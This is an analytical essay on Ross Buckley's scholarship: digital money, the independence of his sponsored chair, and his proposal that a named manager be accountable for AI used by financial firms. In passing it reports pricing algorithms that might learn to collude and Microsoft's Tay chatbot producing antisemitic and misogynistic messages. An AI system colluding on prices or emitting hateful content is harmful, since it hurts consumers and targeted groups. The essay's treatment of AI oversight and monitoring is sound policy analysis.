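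- A CBDC is a claim on the central bank.
- A stablecoin is a token that a private company issues and tries to keep at a steady value, usually one US dollar.
- A tokenised deposit is ordinary money in a bank account, recorded as a token on a distributed ledger or similar system.

In *The Future of Digital Money*, Buckley (2026) compared central bank digital currencies (CBDCs) to a tortoise, stablecoins to a hare and tokenised deposits to a rhino. CBDC development may continue cautiously, while stablecoins may gain users early. He expects tokenised deposits to prove the most durable, because customers already have the money in their accounts and would hardly need to change how they bank. Existing banking regulation would also cover these deposits, whereas a stablecoin depends on the company behind it.

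The argument is convincing for people and businesses that already have a bank account. It is less convincing for those without one, whom Buckley's mobile money research was meant to help and who might find it easier to get a token from a phone company or a central bank. A tokenised deposit is also a claim on one bank, so when a customer pays someone at another bank, the two banks still have to settle with each other. Across borders, they may also use different currencies and ledgers. Tokenised deposits could speed up that settlement, but only if banks agree on common systems, and slow cooperation between banks is part of the problem Buckley wants to solve.

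The Payments System Board has considered matters related to his forecast. CBDCs were on its agenda in February and August 2024 and in March 2025, according to the papers in Right to Know's *Agendas and Minutes of Payments System Board Meetings for 2024 Onwards*. The RBA has also run Project Acacia, a study of how new forms of digital money could settle trades in tokenised assets. The RBA's *Payments System Board Update* (2026) reports that the Board discussed the findings in March 2026 and supported further work with industry, while acknowledging barriers to these markets in Australia. That position is compatible with Buckley's forecast but does not endorse it, because the Board was considering settlement between financial institutions, while he was predicting what customers would use.

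### Sponsorship and independence

In 2016, Buckley complained about who pays for credit ratings. A milder form of that complaint applies to his own sponsors, firms that advise banks and technology companies and pay for a chair in the law that governs those clients.

The comparison with a rating agency is limited, because an agency earned its fee from the seller of the security it was judging, whereas the two firms supported a post for several years. Some of Buckley's proposals would also have burdened the firms' clients, including the TechFin rules he and his co-authors put forward in the year KPMG Law joined, but this is weaker evidence of independence than it seems because law and consulting firms earn money by helping clients comply with new rules. Regtech is the clearest example, since consultants can sell the systems that Buckley and his co-authors wanted firms and regulators to adopt.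 Nothing on the public record suggests that either sponsor influenced a finding. The greater risk is that a scholar in this position might give less attention to questions that would be awkward for both the firms and their clients, which would be hard to detect from published work.

He has been open about his funding. His UNSW profile describes the chair as "research sponsorship", names both firms, and lists four CIFR grants worth about A$875,000 in total, most of them shared with other researchers. One grant paid for a 2015 study of how Australia regulates stored-value payments, a subject of direct interest to Commonwealth Bank, one of CIFR's partners. The firms' names were also part of his title, so readers could see the connection, although the title was sometimes misleading. The Fordham International Law Journal, for example, gave his affiliation only as "KPMG Law", as if he worked there.

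Buckley's outside ties matter more now that he sits on the Payments System Board, because he helps to make rules as well as writing about them. The sponsorship ended in the year he joined, but his profile gives only the year, so it is unclear whether the two overlapped. Some connections remain through other board members. Scott Farrell is strategic counsel at King & Wood Mallesons and an adjunct professor in Buckley's own school at UNSW. Deborah Ralston is a director of the Digital Finance Cooperative Research Centre, where Buckley is a strategic research adviser. The RBA publishes all these roles. Members have a code of conduct, and each of the six agendas from February 2024 to June 2025 includes a declaration of conflicts, though not what anyone declared.

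Buckley is less consistent in disclosing his roles to readers. The author note in his July 2026 article gives his university post and fellowship but omits the Payments System Board. Short author notes often omit things, and a forecast is not a financial interest. But the article favours bank-issued money over its rivals, and readers would probably want to know that he helps set payments policy.

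## The argument for human responsibility when finance uses AI

Buckley came to artificial intelligence (AI) through his work on data. In their TechFin proposals of 2018, he and his co-authors asked regulators to inspect the algorithms of large data companies that move into finance. They then turned to banks and other licensed firms, which increasingly depended on software that their own managers often did not understand. They concluded that a named manager should be responsible for what that software does.

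### Technology as a separate risk

Banking regulators sort risks into types and make banks hold capital against them. The international rules in force before 2008 counted technology failures as "operational risk", which required fairly little capital. Buckley, Arner and colleagues (2020), in *TechRisk*, argued that technology risk had outgrown this category and needed its own. They considered cybersecurity the most significant source of systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads through the financial system and damages the wider economy. They had circulated a first version in November 2019 as *The Dark Side of Digital Financial Transformation*.

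Buckley and colleagues were concerned partly because many firms rely on the same few suppliers. About 25,000 investment professionals used Aladdin, a software platform built by the asset manager BlackRock, to manage about 7 per cent of the world's financial assets. The law usually requires a bank to supervise its own suppliers, but they doubted that a bank could supervise a technology company worth many times more than itself. They also considered a rule requiring every firm to keep copies of its systems with three unrelated cloud providers. This would reduce the dependence but give attackers more targets. And if one of three data feeds disagreed with the others, a broker would not know which to trust.

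The article ends with seven recommendations, the first of which is an early version of the later AI proposal. Every financial firm would appoint a Chief Technology Risk Officer, or an equivalent senior manager, responsible for cyber, technology and data risks. The regulator would create a similar post for itself.

### From working paper to book chapter

*Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues, 2020) followed within months, in February 2020, and set out the main argument. Buckley was the third author, and the fourth was Brian Tang, who founded a law and technology laboratory at the University of Hong Kong. In *Regulating AI in Finance*, a short post for an Oxford law blog, the four wrote that regulating AI purely by traditional means was "nigh impossible".

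The *Sydney Law Review* published a revised version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, in March 2021, with Buckley as first author. Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues (2021) softened "nigh impossible" to "extremely challenging", added a section on legal risks, and answered five objections; the working paper had listed three. They also cited *TechRisk* for the idea of making one person responsible for a firm's technology.

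Buckley, Arner and Zetzsche (2023), without Tang, then turned the argument into a chapter of a Cambridge University Press book on fintech. The summary of the chapter, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, repeats the 2021 description of the problem almost word for word. Another version, with Tang and a fifth author, came out the same year, and its title extended the subject to "other regulated industries".

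### What AI makes worse

By 2019, two-thirds of the firms that answered an official survey of British finance were using machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data without step-by-step instructions from a programmer. They used it mostly to detect money laundering and fraud, serve customers and market products. Buckley and colleagues were concerned with the "black box" problem, the risk that AI produces harmful results that nobody foresaw or noticed. They said this could happen because people might not be able to understand how the system works, or because it might run without anyone supervising it.

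They argued that AI aggravates three existing difficulties. The first is information asymmetry. A software vendor often understands an algorithm far better than the bank that buys it or the regulator that supervises the bank, and may keep the details secret for commercial reasons. The second is dependence on data, because the same system can behave and discriminate differently when its data change. The third is interaction between systems. Trading algorithms that react to each other within milliseconds have caused sudden crashes, and pricing algorithms might learn to keep prices high together without any human agreement.

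The dependence on data can hurt people, as the article's example of a lender shows. The lender judges creditworthiness by how consistently people use their phones, rather than by full financial records. Members of some religions avoid their phones one day a week, as many Orthodox Jews do on the Sabbath. Their records show a gap every seventh day, and the software may lower their scores even though the gap has nothing to do with repaying a loan. Deleting religion from the data would not help, because the lender never recorded it.

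Buckley and colleagues gave this example in a single sentence on poor data, but it can also involve the other two difficulties. A lender that bought the software may not know that regular phone use affects the score. If several lenders buy the same product, they may all reject the same applicant. The bias is also hard to find by testing. A trial on customers who nearly all use their phones daily would not reveal it, and the simplest check, comparing scores across religions, requires information that lenders seldom hold and may not be allowed to collect.

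### Why outside supervision falls short

Buckley and colleagues opposed requiring regulators to license AI systems before firms use them, because licensing is slow and expensive, while programmers amend these systems almost daily. A firm might give up a useful improvement to avoid applying again. Software that learns as it works will also soon differ from the version the regulator approved. This is a good argument against licensing a fixed piece of code, but a weaker one against approving a firm's procedure for testing and changing its models, which is close to what Buckley and colleagues wanted.

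A more unusual idea is to give an algorithm limited legal personality and its own capital. Claims and fines would come out of that capital, and the algorithm would stop operating when the money ran out. The authors objected that nobody could set the right amount of capital for a system whose limits are unclear. It would be cheaper for a regulator to require firms to report the losses their AI causes, and then restrict or ban that AI.

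In some countries a company might lawfully appoint an AI system to its board. The authors accepted that it could do routine work there, but thought it was badly suited to checking compliance, because financial law relies on words such as "fair" and "reasonable" whose meaning depends on context. That objection is weaker now, since current language models can often apply such words sensibly to a set of facts.

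Buckley and his co-authors give a better reason for keeping a person in the post, which is that sanctions such as loss of pay, public criticism and disqualification deter people but not software. Regulators must also usually prove that a firm or its staff were negligent or acted with intent, which is difficult when nobody can reconstruct what the system did.

The fifth example is the tests of whether someone is fit to run a financial firm. EU authorities expect executives to have three years' executive experience, but an AI specialist may have gained that experience at a software company. This shows that the rules are outdated, but does little to show that outside supervision cannot work. That argument rests mainly on licensing and sanctions.

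### Making a manager answer

The authors wanted regulators to stay involved by making firms govern their own AI properly and holding individual managers responsible for it. Much of the necessary law already existed in personal responsibility regimes, which made named senior managers answerable to the regulator for defined parts of a firm's business. Under Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime, which applied to large banks from July 2018, each bank had to give APRA a statement of every senior manager's responsibilities and a map showing how they fitted together. Managers had to act with due care and take reasonable steps to prevent harm to the bank's soundness or reputation. The UK had introduced a similar regime in 2016, and Hong Kong's version for securities firms required a named manager for information technology.

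Buckley and colleagues proposed adding AI to these regimes explicitly. Their "human in the loop" is therefore a manager who is accountable for the system. Elsewhere, the phrase often means someone who approves each decision before it takes effect, which would be impractical for trades that take milliseconds.

They wanted three measures to support this manager. Before buying or using an AI system, a firm would carry out due diligence, including checking the data for bias and gaps. While the firm used the system, someone would have to be able to explain what it did, its limits and what could go wrong. The level of detail would depend on the stakes and on who was asking. In many cases an independent committee would also advise the firm, but the manager would remain responsible. They cited Axon, a maker of police body cameras, which followed its ethics board's advice to keep facial recognition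 out of its cameras, but acknowledged that other committees had achieved less.

In the lending example, due diligence should lead the manager to ask why phone use predicts repayment and whom it might disadvantage. A committee with varied members would be more likely to think of the Sabbath. The manager could then drop phone use from the score, or ask the vendor to ignore regular weekly gaps. These steps require someone to think of the question, but not a full account of the algorithm's inner workings.

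It is less clear how strict the manager's liability would be. In one passage the authors wrote that if a firm fails to develop a culture of diligence, the manager and the board remain responsible for any harm. In another, they treated diligence and explainability as the key to a manager's defence. The second reading fits the Australian duty to take reasonable steps. Under it, managers could not excuse themselves by saying they did not understand a black-box AI system, but could defend themselves by showing that they had seriously tried to. The proposal's effect would then depend on what regulators and courts accept as a serious attempt.

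### The Westpac case

Software faults contributed to the largest civil penalty in Australian history. In 2020 the Federal Court confirmed a penalty of A$1.3 billion against Westpac, one of the country's largest banks, for failures that included 23 million breaches of financial crime law over five years. Buckley and colleagues traced many of the breaches to programming "glitches" in software that the bank had developed to handle money transfers. The suspicious transfers it failed to report included payments for child exploitation abroad.

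The article does not describe this software as AI. Programmers could presumably have read the code, so the case is weak evidence about systems that nobody can understand. It is an example of the other cause of the black box problem, inadequate supervision, and it supports making one manager responsible for monitoring the system. The penalty fell on the bank. Personal responsibility regimes apply to individuals as well, which partly addresses Buckley's older complaint about bankers who took risks without bearing the losses.

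### How well the replies hold up

Buckley and colleagues argued that personal liability gives senior managers a strong reason to learn about their AI systems and improve internal controls. They were answering the objection that, if regulators cannot control AI, there is no clear reason to expect a manager who did not build it to do better. They added that firms could fit an off switch and plan for its use. They cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing antisemitic and misogynistic messages within 16 hours of its release because of what users had taught it.

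Giving managers an incentive to understand a system does not make the system easier to understand. Unlike regulators, however, managers can refuse to buy a product, demand better terms or choose a simpler model. The reply is therefore convincing about the decision to adopt AI, but less convincing once the firm depends on the system. Microsoft could withdraw a chatbot with little disruption, whereas a bank that switches off its fraud checks must either stop payments or let them through unchecked.

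*TechRisk* also creates a difficulty for this reply. The 2021 article says that AI can meet the required standard "if the procuring institution insists". A year earlier, Buckley, Arner and Zetzsche had argued that even the largest banks could not police the biggest technology companies. Each statement may be true of different suppliers, but a manager whose bank depends on one of those companies has much less power to insist.

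Another objection is that managers will not restrain a system that makes money, just as bankers before 2008 had little reason to stop selling complex securities that they did not understand. The authors answered that the threat of personal sanctions gives managers a reason to restrain such systems, and that a review committee adds a second check. This is plausible if sanctions are likely. These measures work less well against collusion between algorithms at different firms, because each manager can see only their own firm's part, and the authors admitted that the usual safeguards may not be enough there. A competition authority that can compare several firms' data seems better placed to detect such collusion, so outside supervision remains necessary for at least this risk.

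Buckley and his co-authors took seriously the danger that liability would deter innovation, and that good managers might avoid jobs involving AI and leave them to less thoughtful people. They suggested rewards for responsible conduct, continuing education, and a mixture of individual and collective duties. For start-ups, they suggested that regulators could assess the leaders' experience as a group, so that a programmer could serve alongside a former banker. These are sensible ways to reduce the burden, but the article offers no evidence of the size of the deterrent effect, so it is unclear whether they would be enough.

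The last item is a complaint about the industry. The authors had seen senior people at major Australian banks accept assurances from AI developers that they would not have accepted from other suppliers. The authors recommended asking seven questions by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, including whether something simpler would work as well and whether the system can recognise its own uncertainty. This may be their most practical advice, since a manager can ask these questions without technical training.

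Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the blame may fall on a person who had little control over it, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The article does not address this danger directly. A senior manager usually has more power than the pilots and other operators Elish discussed. But a firm could give the title to someone who has no budget and cannot stop a profitable product, which would protect the firm and its directors without making anyone safer. The Hong Kong rules partly address this problem by taking account of the authority a manager actually has. Any regime that names a manager for AI would need a similar test and would need to give that manager the power to switch the system off.

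### Regulation since 2021

Australia has since extended personal responsibility from banks to insurers and pension funds. The Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023 replaced the banking regime, taking effect for banks in March 2024 and for insurers and pension funds a year later. ASIC now administers the rules jointly with APRA. The government's 2020 proposal, which Buckley and his co-authors had described, included civil penalties for managers who breach their duties. Parliament left those out, although the regulators can still disqualify a manager. The deterrent is therefore weaker than Buckley and his co-authors expected, but the rules are also less likely to drive good managers away.

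AI has meanwhile become a regular concern of both regulators. In January, Talwani (2026) reported in *AI, operational failures key regulatory risks for ASIC in 2026* that ASIC expected AI to be among the main influences on regulation that year. APRA issued expectations on AI risk and governance to banks, insurers and pension funds on 30 April 2026, according to Charltons Quantum's *AI News*. ASIC followed on 8 May with a letter urging licensed firms to review their cyber defences in view of AI. The law firm Mallesons warns in *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence* (2026) that a weak AI strategy can create operational risk for firms that APRA supervises, so the category from which *TechRisk* proposed removing technology is still in use.

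The technology has changed more than the law since the 2021 article, which dealt mainly with systems that score customers, trade securities or answer questions. Firms can now use AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. A firm learns less from checking an agent before buying it, because the agent's behaviour depends on the tasks and access that staff later give it. A responsible manager would also have to control what the agent may do, such as whether it can move money, and keep a record of what it did.

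*Regulating at the Speed of Autonomy* (2026), a preprint on AI agents, considers whether Australia's broad principles can keep up better than detailed legislation such as the EU's AI Act. Using Westpac as one of its cases, it concludes that the Australian approach depends on a public body with real power to enforce the rules across industries. This conclusion is compatible with Buckley's proposal, because a manager's responsibility means little without enforcement, but it gives the outside authority a larger role than he and his co-authors did.

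One of their reasons for doubting outside supervision no longer holds. They wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, no software yet existed to monitor a self-learning AI's conduct. Developers now monitor AI models with automated tools, which are often AI models themselves. These tools are imperfect, but they could let a regulator keep checking a system after approving it, which weakens the case against licensing. They could also help the responsible manager, who would have to be responsible for the monitor too.

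Buckley does not appear to have revised the argument in light of these changes. Among the books, chapters and articles on his UNSW page, the latest with AI in their titles date from 2023. Arner has continued with the topic in *AI in Finance*, a set of lecture slides from July 2026 under his name alone, where he cites the 2020 working paper and sets out a risk-based approach to governing AI.
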